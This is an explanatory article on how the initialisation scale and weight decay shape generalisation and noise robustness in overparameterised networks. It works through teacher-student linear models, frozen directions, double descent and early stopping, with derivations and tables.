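# Small initial weights, weight decay and the robustness of overparameterised neural networks

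## What is claimed about small initial weights and weight decay?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The initialisation scale sets the size of the random starting weights, and weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Researchers have claimed that small initial weights and weight decay lead large networks to solutions that predict well on new data and withstand wrong labels or disturbed inputs. The claim matters most for overparameterised networks, which have more trainable parameters than training examples, because the data alone do not determine which solution training reaches.

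### Many solutions to the same data

Training error is a network's average error on the examples from which it learns, and test error is its average error on new examples from the same source. A network generalises well when its test error is low. Gradient descent reduces the training error, or loss, L(w), step by step. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights w change, and moves a short way in the opposite direction:

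w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Most training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Theorists often let η shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows in proportion. The steps then merge into a smooth path called gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w), which is easier to solve exactly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that ordinary gradient descent settles near a minimum only if η stays below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss there.

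A model with two weights shows why the starting point can matter. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount because the two inputs are equal. It therefore ends at (1, 1) if it starts at (0, 0), and at (4, −2) if it starts at (3, −3). Both solutions have zero training error, but on the new input (1, −1) they predict 0 and 6 respectively.

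The solution (1, 1) is also the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Lavie and colleagues note that, in linear regression generally, gradient descent started at zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, which fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. They illustrate this by fitting curves such as tanh with more polynomials than there are noisy samples. In the standard scaling, high-degree polynomials take smaller typical values and so need larger coefficients. Gradient descent therefore fits most of the curve with low-degree polynomials and uses the others sparingly, mainly to fit the remaining noise. The test error can be low even though the training error is zero, which is known as benign overfitting.

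Large networks have far more freedom than this. Advani and Saxe (2017) give the example of VGG in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. VGG is an image-recognition network with 155 million parameters that learned from 1.2 million images. Its sample ratio r = P/N, the number of training examples P divided by the number of parameters N, is about 0.008. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* that, for such models, knowing which functions a network can represent is often not enough to tell good solutions from bad ones. An explanation must also account for the training process. The built-in preference of that process for some solutions over others is called implicit regularisation, in contrast to an explicit penalty that the designer adds.

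### The two settings

Training usually starts from weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, whose standard deviation s is called the initialisation scale. A small initialisation is one with s well below the usual value. That value depends on the network, because a unit with d inputs adds up d random terms, and the typical size of their sum grows with √d. A common rule, Kaiming initialisation, compensates for this. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) uses a version in which s equals 1/√d in the first layer, or about 0.036 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A linear model can start with all its weights at exactly zero, but a network with hidden layers generally cannot, because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layers as factors. If all the weights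 are zero, the gradient is also zero and training never changes them.

Weight decay acts throughout training. With decay of strength λ, the gradient descent step becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

For instance, at η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, each step removes a thousandth of every weight before adding the correction from the data. Ordinary gradient descent on L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, gives the same formula, because the gradient of the added term is λw. Statisticians call this term an L2 penalty. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Tikhonov's 1943 work on ill-posed problems, and names a 1991 paper by Krogh and Hertz as one of the first systematic studies of it in neural networks.

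Adding an L2 penalty to the loss is not equivalent to shrinking every weight by the same fraction under Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. Adam also divides the penalty's gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, therefore moved the shrinking outside the division. In their variant, AdamW, every weight shrinks by the same fraction per step.

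### Teacher and student

It is hard to say how much of a real network's error comes from its starting weights, because nobody knows the true rule behind a collection of photographs. Theorists get round this with a teacher-student model, in which they choose the rule themselves. In the version of Advani and Saxe, the teacher is a linear rule with N random weights w̄ of variance σ_w². It labels P random inputs x according to

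y = w̄·x + ε

where ε is random noise of variance σ_ε². The student is a linear model of the same form. It sees only the inputs and the noisy labels, and learns by gradient descent on the mean squared error.

The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = σ_w²/σ_ε². Advani and Saxe scale the inputs so that their expected squared length is one. The noiseless part of the label then has variance σ_w², so the SNR is also the ratio of this variance to the noise variance in the labels. At an SNR of 5, even a student identical to the teacher has a test error of 0.2σ_w², because it cannot predict the noise in new labels. Only the error above this amount depends on how the student learns.

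The student trains repeatedly on the same P examples, so it can fit the noise in them as well as the rule. Its test error may then fall at first and rise later, while its training error keeps falling. Advani and Saxe call this rise overtraining. It could not occur if every step used fresh examples.

The analysis is "high-dimensional", meaning that the numbers of examples and parameters both grow while the ratio r of examples to parameters stays the same. Classical statistics, by contrast, usually fixes the number of parameters and lets the number of examples grow until the data determine every weight. Here, at a ratio of one half, data remain scarce whether there are 500 examples for 1,000 weights or 5 million for 10 million. Random differences between datasets still average out as the system grows, so a formula for the average error describes almost any single large case. Simon, Kunin and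 colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare such limits to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and apply to real gases.

### Lazy and rich learning

The linear student has no hidden layers. A network with hidden layers computes intermediate quantities called features. In lazy learning, the features stay close to their random starting values during training, and the model behaves almost like a linear one. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term for models that behave like their linear approximation around the starting weights. In rich learning, training reorganises the features to suit the task.

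The neural tangent kernel (NTK) can be used to measure the difference between lazy and rich learning. It is a matrix with one entry for each pair of examples. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights at the two examples, and it measures how strongly a small weight change prompted by one example alters the output on the other. The matrix hardly changes during training in lazy learning but changes substantially in rich learning.

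The smallest network with a hidden layer is f(x) = abx, with one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second. Its NTK is (a² + b²)xx′. Suppose that fitting the data requires the product ab to rise by 1. If both weights start at 10, each has to grow only to about 10.05, and the kernel changes by one per cent. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow to about 1.005, and the kernel becomes roughly a hundred times larger. This matches the usual association of low-variance initial weights with rich learning and high-variance ones with lazy learning, which *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Dominé, Braun and colleagues, 2023) describes as traditional. However, the variance of the initial weights does not define whether learning is rich or lazy, which also depends on the network's width and the learning rate.

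### Meanings of robustness

Researchers use the word "robust" for several properties that a network can have separately.

Label noise is error in the training targets. It may be random fluctuation, like ε in the teacher-student model, or a wrong class, as when an annotator marks a cat as a dog. A training method tolerates label noise if the resulting network still gives correct answers on new examples. In the teacher-student model, this tolerance is hard to separate from ordinary generalisation, because the student learns from noisy labels and its test error reflects how well it tolerates them.

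Tolerance of random input noise is a property of a trained network. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to the test inputs and measure the resulting mean squared error. Their robustness score is the smallest bound that this error stays within with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, so a lower score is better. They also define the squared difference between a network's outputs with and without the noise. Distinguishing this difference from the error is useful because a network that gives the same output for every input is perfectly stable under noise but has no predictive value.

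An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to alter the model's answer. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, observe that research has traditionally treated such perturbations separately from label noise, although both are forms of data contamination. Adversarial perturbations can also have a much larger effect than random ones of the same length. For a linear score w·x, a perturbation of length ρ changes the score by up to ρ‖w‖, with the largest change when it points along w. A random perturbation of that length in d dimensions typically changes the score by only about ρ‖w‖/√d. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this relation to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too curved. Random noise must be about √d times as long as the distance to the boundary before it changes the answer, which is a factor of 28 for a 784-pixel image. Good results under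 random noise are therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker.

The linear score also shows why small weights need not make decisions robust. Halving w halves the effect of every perturbation, but it halves the score too, so a classifier that depends only on the sign of the score makes the same decisions as before.

### The strong and the weak claim

Advani and Saxe argue that small initial weights are critical for generalisation when data are limited relative to the size of the model. For corrupted labels, *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) identifies the distance between initial and final weights as a key quantity, and presents this as consistent with weight decay. The correspondence is close only if the weights start near zero, because weight decay pulls them towards zero rather than towards their initial values.

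*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) argues that weight decay helps with adversarial robustness, ordinary generalisation and training on noisy labels. Its adversarial results come from networks that were also trained on perturbed inputs, so they concern decay added to another defence. Melamed and colleagues argue that either a smaller initialisation scale or an L2 penalty can make a two-layer network more robust to perturbations in directions along which the training data do not vary.

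The strong form of the claim is that, in overparameterised networks generally, lowering s and adding weight decay each improve test error and tolerance of label noise, random input noise and adversarial perturbations. The intuition is that small weights produce simple, smooth functions, which can neither fit the noise in the labels nor change sharply when the input changes.

In the weak form of the claim, each choice removes one identifiable source of error. Small initial weights remove the arbitrary contribution of starting values that training never corrects, such as the 3 and −3 in the two-weight model. Weight decay limits the growth of weights that serve only to fit noise. Smaller initial weights should therefore bring little benefit when the data determine every weight, and weight decay should bring little when there is hardly any noise to fit. Neither choice will necessarily help against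 an attack that exploits something the network correctly learned from its data.

Decay can also do harm, which the strong form leaves out. In the two-weight model, with half the squared error as the loss and decay of λ = 0.5, the weights settle at (0.8, 0.8) and the prediction for the training example is 1.6 instead of 2. Decay has removed an error if the true value was 1.6 and the rest was noise, but it has introduced one if the true value was 2.

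## Why does a large model keep traces of its starting weights?

Gradient descent can change the weights of a linear model only along directions that the training inputs cover. In the two-weight model, this was the line through (1, 1), so training could never have removed the start at (3, −3), which lies at right angles to it. Any linear model with fewer examples than weights has directions that the inputs don't cover. Advani and Saxe calculated how many there are in the teacher-student model, how quickly training moves the weights along the covered directions, and the resulting test error.

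### The solution along one direction

Let X be the matrix whose P columns are the training inputs, and let y be the row of their P labels. Under gradient flow, the student's row of N weights w changes according to

τ dw/dt = yXᵀ − wXXᵀ

where the time constant τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate η. The matrix XXᵀ, called the input correlation matrix, makes this equation hard to read, because it lets the change in each weight depend on the values of all the others.

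Advani and Saxe remove this coupling by describing the weights along the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. XXᵀ has N eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Each eigenvalue, written μ below, is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along its eigenvector. It is large along directions in which the inputs vary strongly and zero along directions in which no input has a component. In the two-weight model, the eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 2 and the eigenvector (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.

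Let z be the student's weight along one eigenvector and z̄ the teacher's. Inserting the teacher's noisy labels into the equation gives

τ dz/dt = μ(z̄ − z) + √μ ε̃

where ε̃ is a random number with the same variance as the label noise, σ_ε². No other direction appears in the equation, so it has a simple solution:

z̄ − z(t) = (z̄ − z(0)) e^(−μt/τ) − (ε̃/√μ)(1 − e^(−μt/τ))

The test error follows by squaring this difference and averaging over random teachers, starting weights and noise. The cross terms vanish because these three are independent and have mean zero. With the noise in new labels added, the result is

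E(t) = σ_ε² + the average over all N directions of [(σ_w² + s²) e^(−2μt/τ) + (σ_ε²/μ)(1 − e^(−μt/τ))²]

The term with σ_w² + s² is the remaining distance between student and teacher. It starts at the sum of the two variances, because the student's starting weights are independent of the teacher's, and it shrinks during training. The term with σ_ε²/μ is the noise the student has fitted, and it grows from zero.

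Overtraining results from the competition between the two. Suppose the teacher's weights have variance 1, the label noise has variance 0.2 and the student starts at zero. Along a direction with μ = 1, the error falls from 1 to about 0.17 at time 1.8τ, then rises slightly to 0.2. Along a direction with μ = 0.01, it falls only to 0.95 at about 4.9τ, then climbs to 20. The inputs hardly vary along the second direction, so the student needs a very large weight there to fit even small errors in the labels. That weight takes around τ/μ, or 100τ, to build up, so stopping early avoids most of the increase in error.

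If μ is exactly zero, the right-hand side of the equation for z is also zero, so z stays at z(0). The directions with zero eigenvalues make up the frozen subspace. Usually every weight still changes during training, so the freezing is visible only along the eigenvectors. When the two-weight model started at (3, −3), both weights changed, but their difference stayed at 6.

*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) explains that linear models with many outputs have the same solution. Their starting weights also fade separately along each eigenvector, at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

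### Frozen and slow directions

The test error therefore depends on how many eigenvalues are zero and how many are close to it. P inputs can span at most P of the N dimensions, so when r is below 1, at least N − P directions contain no training input and have zero eigenvalues. For random inputs the number is exactly N − P, a fraction 1 − r of all directions. A linear model with VGG's sample ratio of about 0.008 would have more than 99 per cent of its directions frozen.

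The other eigenvalues follow from a result in random matrix theory. For large N and P and independent input components of variance 1/N, they always spread out in the same way, called the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. They lie between

μ₋ = (1 − √r)² and μ₊ = (1 + √r)²

and their density at μ is √((μ₊ − μ)(μ − μ₋)) / (2πμ).

With twice as many examples as weights (r = 2), all eigenvalues lie between about 0.17 and 5.8, so training eventually corrects the weights in every direction, and no direction amplifies the noise greatly. With half as many examples as weights (r = 0.5), half of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between about 0.09 and 2.9. Training doesn't change the weights in the zero-eigenvalue directions, so these directions add a constant error but cannot fit noise. There is a gap between zero and the eigenvalues of the directions that can fit noise.

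At r = 1 the gap closes. The eigenvalues run from 0 to 4, and their density grows without limit towards zero. Many directions are then neither frozen nor well covered by the data, and these can absorb very large amounts of noise. This happens because, when there are nearly as many examples as dimensions, a new input lies almost entirely within the space that the earlier inputs cover. The part outside that space has a squared length of only about 1 − r, so the student needs a large weight along it to fit whatever is new in the label. Once there are many more examples than dimensions, every direction has several inputs to support it.

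Averaging over the distribution gives the test error after unlimited training:

- for r < 1: E = (1 − r)(σ_w² + s²) + σ_ε² r/(1 − r) + σ_ε²
- for r > 1: E = σ_ε² r/(r − 1)

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves these formulas for a student that starts at zero. The term with s² comes from the frozen directions in Advani and Saxe's solution. With a zero start and the same variances as before, the final error is 0.4 at r = 2, 2.2 at r = 1.1, 20 at r = 0.99 and 0.9 at r = 0.5. This rise and renewed fall in test error as a model grows past r = 1 is called double descent.

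Despite the renewed fall in error, the larger model still does worse here. Each additional weight reduces the fitted noise but also adds an unknown part to the teacher's rule, and the frozen directions leave more of that rule unlearned. Below r = 1, the lowest final error in this example is about 0.89, at r = 0.55, which is more than twice the error at r = 2. Hastie and colleagues show that, with independent inputs and a student of the same form as the teacher, the lowest error always occurs with more examples than weights.

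Advani and Saxe compared the predicted curves with simulations of 300 weights at sample ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. They started the student's weights at zero, set the signal-to-noise ratio to 5 and repeated each run 20 times. The simulated training and test errors agreed closely with the theory throughout training.

### The cost of a large start

In the formula for r < 1, the frozen directions contribute (1 − r)(σ_w² + s²). The σ_w² term is unavoidable, because the data contain no information about the teacher's weights in those directions. The designer adds the s² term by starting from random weights. Zero is the best starting guess because the teacher's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, and any random guess adds its own variance to the error. This harm depends on the starting weights being unrelated to the teacher's. Large starting weights that happened to resemble the teacher's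 would reduce the error.

Advani and Saxe also give a closed formula for the error of a student that does not train to the end. With A = σ_w² + s² and g = σ_ε²/A, it is

E = (A/2)[1 − r − g + √((g + r − 1)² + 4g)] + σ_ε²

The formula assumes that the student minimises the squared error plus a penalty of strength g on the squared distance from its starting weights. This penalty acts like early stopping, which also leaves the weights near their starting values. Ordinary weight decay would instead erase those values in the frozen directions.

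Measuring all weights from the student's starting point shows why A contains both variances. The student then starts at zero, and the teacher's weights have variance σ_w² + s². A large random start is therefore equivalent to a zero start with a teacher whose weights are larger and harder to learn.

The table gives the test error for a teacher variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.2. The "penalty" columns use the closed formula, and the "end" columns use the formulas for unlimited training.

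| Sample ratio r | Penalty, s² = 0 | Penalty, s² = 1 | End, s² = 0 | End, s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.12 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.74 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At r = 0.5, raising the starting variance from 0 to 1 raises the error from about 0.82 to 1.35, which is worse than the 1.2 error of a model that always outputs zero. At r = 2, the same change raises the error only from about 0.35 to 0.37, and unlimited training removes the difference. At r = 1, no direction is frozen, but the starting weights still affect a student that stops early, because it has to stop before their effect has faded along the slow directions.

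The error depends on the square of s, so shrinking the starting weights further makes little difference once they are small compared with the teacher's weights. With s = 0.1, a tenth of the typical size of the teacher's weights, the error at r = 0.5 is 0.827, compared with 0.822 when the weights start at exactly zero.

When the noise is weak, the closed formula for the error simplifies to three cases. For r below 1, the error is the constant σ_ε² plus a term proportional to σ_w² + s². At r = 1, that term is instead proportional to the square root of σ_w² + s². For r above 1, the error does not depend on s.

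### Students with a hidden layer

The linear solution extends most directly to a network in which training changes only the output weights and leaves the first layer at its random values. The outputs of the hidden units then replace the inputs in the solution. If there are more hidden units than examples, the output weights keep their initial values along the surplus directions.

Advani and Saxe simulated such networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A teacher with 30 hidden units and 15 inputs labelled 300 examples at an SNR of 1. The students had between 1 and 16,326 hidden units, and they averaged the results over 50 random seeds. As in the linear model, overtraining was worst when the number of trainable weights was close to the number of examples, at about 300 hidden units.

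The best size depended on when training stopped. When each student was stopped at its best point, the largest, with 16,326 units, had the lowest test error. After long training, the best student had only about 60 units. The output weights started at zero in these runs, so the results show the effect of early stopping when the starting weights do no harm, but they do not measure the effect of the starting scale.

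Advani and Saxe then trained both layers, which gave each hidden unit 16 trainable weights. Overtraining again peaked roughly where the total number of weights matched the 300 examples, at about 19 hidden units. A student with 34,430 hidden units performed well with early stopping, but after long training the best student had about 5. These results agreed only approximately with the linear theory, which predicts that the error at the peak grows without limit. In these networks it levelled off at a high value.

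Whether large students needed early stopping depended on the amount of noise. At an SNR of 10, with the first layer fixed, the student with 16,326 units had the lowest error of all sizes even after long training. At an SNR of 0.01, the same network fitted the almost random labels perfectly and generalised badly.

The 2020 journal version, which Advani and Saxe wrote with Haim Sompolinsky, tests the starting scale directly. It divides the final error of a network with a fixed first layer into three parts:

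- **Approximation error** remains even with the best possible output weights, because the network cannot represent the rule exactly.
- **Overfitting error** comes from fitting noise in a finite dataset.
- **Null-space error** comes from the frozen directions and includes a term proportional to s².

In a simulation with 50 noiseless examples and a 20-unit teacher, large initial weights raised the error of a student with 200 hidden units but not that of a student with 10. The frozen subspace predicts this, since only the larger student has more hidden units than examples. The simulation also shows that overtraining can occur without label noise, because the part of the rule that a student is too simple to represent acts much like noise.

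Advani and Saxe checked these results on real data by training networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 7s from 9s, using 1,024 images from the MNIST collection. Overtraining again peaked at intermediate network sizes, and the largest networks performed best, even at the end of training. The peak was weaker than in the other experiments, which Advani and Saxe attribute to shorter training (5,000 passes through the data, compared with 75,000 to 150,000) and to the limit on network size, with at most 1,740 hidden units. Short training is itself a form of early stopping, so the result provides little evidence of how large networks would perform on these images after much longer training.

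*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that ReLU networks also fitted moderate noise only after long training, and sooner on the smaller of two datasets. After 10,000 steps with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the error on noiseless labels was still close to that of a least-squares fit. By step 200,000, the training loss had fallen below that of the least-squares fit, a sign that the network was fitting the noise.

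### Wide networks in lazy learning

A network that learns in all its layers can still have a frozen subspace if learning is lazy. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights at each example then plays the role of the input. Fitting the data does not change the weights in directions orthogonal to all these gradients.

Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020), in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, prove this for sufficiently wide ReLU networks with any number of layers. After full training, the network's output is the sum of two functions, up to an error that shrinks with width. One is the simplest fit to the data, as measured by the neural tangent kernel, and it hardly depends on the starting weights. The other comes from the part of the starting weights that training leaves unchanged. It is zero on every training example, so it has no effect on the training error,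 but it generally raises the error on new examples.

Depth makes this leftover more sensitive to the starting scale s. If the biases (the constant terms added in each unit) start at zero, the leftover function of a network with L layers of weights grows as s^L, because the output contains the product of those layers. Its contribution to the squared error grows as s^(2L), so doubling s in a network with three layers of weights multiplies it by 64, compared with 4 in the linear student.

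Nonnenmacher and colleagues tested the prediction on 100 MNIST images of 0s and 1s. They trained networks with two and three layers of weights, up to 4,000 units wide, until the training error was below 0.00001. At large starting scales the test error grew at the predicted rate, and at small ones it settled at the level of the simplest fit. They advise against starting with a very small s because tiny gradients then slow training. They suggest lowering s in steps and stopping when the error on held-out examples no longer improves.

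The leftover can also be removed without shrinking the weights. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) expresses it as the network's initial output function minus the network's best reconstruction of that function from its values at the training inputs. If the initial output is zero everywhere, nothing is left over. The paper achieves this with antisymmetrical initialisation, which pairs the network with an identical copy and subtracts the copy's output. The weights keep their usual size and the neural tangent kernel stays the same, but the extra test error disappears. In lazy learning, then, large initial weights do harm through the arbitrary function they compute at the start. The effect of this function cannot be separated from the size of the weights in a linear student, because its output is zero everywhere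 only if its weights are zero.

Training can also remove the frozen part of the starting weights. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that does this in deep linear networks by shrinking the weights in the frozen directions. With this algorithm, the final test error was the same whatever the starting scale, whereas with ordinary gradient descent it depended on that scale. This supports the view that the frozen directions cause the dependence, at least in linear networks.

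Traces of the starting weights also survive in transformers, the networks behind most language models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared models built like Alibaba's Qwen, trained on about 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, with their untrained versions. A statistical test linked every trained model to its starting weights, with p-values below 0.01. However, a detectable trace does not necessarily raise the test error, and this result does not establish that frozen directions preserve the trace.

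### Limits of the model

The calculation assumes independent Gaussian inputs, but the Gaussian shape matters little. Hastie and colleagues prove that training from zero gives the same final errors for any independent, equally scaled input components whose distribution does not have very heavy tails. Independence matters much more. Advani and Saxe caution that strongly correlated inputs can deviate substantially from the Marchenko-Pastur distribution.

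Correlations can even reverse the effect of model size. Hastie and colleagues analyse a setup in which the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors and the true rule depends on those same factors. Each added weight comes with another measurement of these factors rather than an unrelated unknown. In natural versions of this setup, when training starts from zero weights, the final error keeps falling as weights are added and is lowest when they vastly outnumber the examples.

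Correlations also change how much a large start harms predictions. The leftover weights affect a prediction only if the new input has a component along the frozen directions. In the independent model, new inputs vary equally in all directions, so the leftover weights have their full effect. If the corner pixels are black in every training photograph, the weights on those pixels never change, but they do no harm as long as the corners of new photographs are also black. They can affect predictions again if someone alters those pixels.

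The squared loss is another restriction. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, its weights grow without limit, so Zhang and colleagues exclude this loss from their results. The gradient of a linear classifier is still a combination of the training inputs, so the frozen directions still do not change. Their influence on the chosen class should shrink as the other weights grow, but this can take a very long time. Nonnenmacher and colleagues stopped their experiments at the same low training error and found that the starting scale had similar effects with cross-entropy and squared loss.

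Finally, the derivation assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset. Nonnenmacher and colleagues show that, for wide networks and small learning rates, stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches, reaches practically the same solution. Adaptive optimisers can reach a different one. For example, a linear model might have the single training input (2, 1) and the target 5. From a zero start, gradient descent reaches the weights (2, 1). AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam that rescales steps in a similar way, moves both weights equally and ends at about (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit the example, but AdaGrad has moved the weights along a direction in which gradient descent leaves them unchanged, and small initial weights do not prevent this.

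The results also change if the student sees each example only once. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) studied two-layer students that receive a fresh noisy example at every step in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*. Frozen directions then give a larger student no protection, because new inputs keep arriving along all of them. For small learning rates and sigmoidal units (whose response is a smooth S-shaped curve), the final error grows in proportion to the learning rate, the noise variance and how many more hidden units the student has than the teacher.

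## What does weight decay change in the solvable model?

Without decay, the linear student keeps its starting weights along the frozen directions and can fit a lot of noise along directions that the inputs barely cover. Weight decay adds one term to the equation for each direction, and the equation is still easy to solve. In the solution, decay reduces both problems but also shrinks weights that the student has learned correctly.

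### The solution with decay

Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples. Along a direction with eigenvalue μ, the student's weight z then changes according to

τ dz/dt = μ(z̄ − z) + √μ ε̃ − λz

where z̄ is the teacher's weight and ε̃ is the noise, as before. The solution is

z(t) = z_∞ + (z(0) − z_∞) e^(−(μ+λ)t/τ), with z_∞ = (μz̄ + √μ ε̃)/(μ + λ)

In the frozen directions μ is zero, so z_∞ is also zero and the starting weight decays as e^(−λt/τ). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies a weight in these directions by 0.99995. About 37 per cent of the starting weight remains after 20,000 steps, and less than 1 per cent after 100,000. A training run of a few thousand steps would leave most of it.

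In directions with a small but non-zero eigenvalue, decay limits the fitted noise. The noise adds √μ ε̃/(μ + λ) to the final weight instead of ε̃/√μ, and the size of the first expression is never more than |ε̃|/(2√λ).

Decay also shrinks the true signal, because the final weight contains only a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the teacher's weight. At λ = 0.2, that fraction is 83 per cent along a direction with μ = 1, but only 5 per cent along one with μ = 0.01.

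The table shows the final error along three directions, for a teacher variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.2 and a student that starts at zero.

| Eigenvalue μ | Error without decay | Fitted noise, λ = 0.2 | Lost signal, λ = 0.2 | Error with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.045 | 0.907 | 0.952 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.167 |

Along the direction with μ = 0.01, decay cuts the error from 20 to 0.95, mostly by shrinking the student's weight towards zero. A weight of exactly zero would give an error of 1.

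### The best strength

Averaged over teachers and noise, the final error along one direction is

(λ²σ_w² + μσ_ε²)/(μ + λ)²

Its derivative with respect to λ is 2μ(λσ_w² − σ_ε²)/(μ + λ)³. The derivative is negative when λ is below σ_ε²/σ_w² and positive when λ is above it. The best strength is therefore

λ = σ_ε²/σ_w² = 1/SNR

The eigenvalue μ does not appear in this result, so the same λ is best for every direction. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, derived this optimum and pointed out that it holds for any set of eigenvalues. They also showed that even an infinitesimal decay, given enough time, selects the smallest-norm solution among those that fit the data. On average over teachers, this solution is the best of them.

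Deep learning software usually averages the loss over the P examples instead of summing it, which divides the optimal weight decay by P. With 400 examples and an SNR of 5, the optimal decay is then 0.0005, the value in the example above.

Advani and Saxe note that no method can achieve a lower average test error than this penalty if the teacher's weights and the noise are Gaussian. The penalty then encodes exactly what is known about the teacher before any data arrive, which is that its weights have mean zero and variance σ_w². The solution is therefore the average of all possible teachers, weighted by their probability given the data, and this average minimises the expected squared error.

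Ordinary decay at this strength also makes the final error independent of the starting scale. At r = 0.5, with the variances used above, the error settles at 0.82 even if the starting weights are as large as the teacher's. A penalty on the distance from the same starting weights would leave it at 1.35. In this model, decay and small starting weights therefore remove the same error, but decay needs a long training run to do so.

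For networks with hidden layers, Krogh and Hertz could only analyse small changes around a set of weights that fits the data. A small decay again selects the nearby solution with the smallest norm, but they could not prove that this is the best choice in general. They tested decay on NetTalk, the task of learning to pronounce English text. Their network had about 8,400 weights and trained on 400 to 5,000 words. A decay of 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 other words after 300 passes through the data. It also reduced the lowest error reached during training. The share of wrongly pronounced sounds fell too, but by less.

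### Stopping early instead

A student that starts at zero and trains without decay until time t has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−μt/τ) of the teacher's weight along each direction. Decay at the best strength ends with a fraction μ/(μ + 1/SNR). Setting the two equal gives the stopping time of Advani and Saxe:

t = (τ/μ) ln(1 + μ·SNR)

At an SNR of 5, this gives the times from the earlier example, 1.8τ for μ = 1 and 4.9τ for μ = 0.01. Training stops in all directions at once, so early stopping cannot match the best decay in every direction. Advani and Saxe still found that, at this SNR, well-timed early stopping from zero weights came within 3 per cent of the lowest possible error at every sample ratio. The gap was largest near r = 1, where the eigenvalues are most spread out.

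The formula also gives a later best stopping time for less noisy data. For μ = 1, it rises from 1.8τ at an SNR of 5 to 3.9τ at 50 and 6.2τ at 500. Each tenfold increase in SNR adds only about 2.3τ because the remaining signal shrinks exponentially during training. This logarithmic growth applies only when μ·SNR is large. In very weak directions, the best stopping time is close to τ·SNR.

With the best penalty, cleaner data also lead to larger weights. The average squared weight along a direction is σ_w²μ/(μ + 1/SNR), which increases with the SNR. Advani and Saxe suggest that this could explain why, when two linear models use different transformations of the same inputs, the one with larger weights sometimes generalises better, since its transformation may reveal more of the signal.

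Whether decay or early stopping is better in general depends on which directions carry the signal. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) proves that, for any set of inputs, gradient flow stopped at time 1/λ has at most 1.69 times the estimation error of a penalty λ. The two methods have almost the same effect along weak directions but differ along strong ones. At λ = 0.2 and μ = 1, the penalty leaves 17 per cent of the true weight unlearned, while stopping at 5τ leaves 0.7 per cent.

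This difference favours early stopping when most of the signal lies in strong directions. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that gradient descent's error above the noise floor is always at most a constant factor times that of a comparable penalty. On some problems, however, even the best penalty has a larger error than gradient descent, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) concludes that the best penalty can be nearly optimal while the best early stopping cannot. The two results are compatible because early stopping can be slightly worse on one class of problems without ever being worse by more than a constant factor.

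### How tuned decay removes the error peak

Small eigenvalues cause the error peak at r = 1, but with the best weight decay, the error along each direction is σ_ε²/(μ + 1/SNR). This is at most σ_w², the error of a student with zero weight along that direction. In the running example, the best decay reduces the total error at r = 0.99 from 20 to 0.56.

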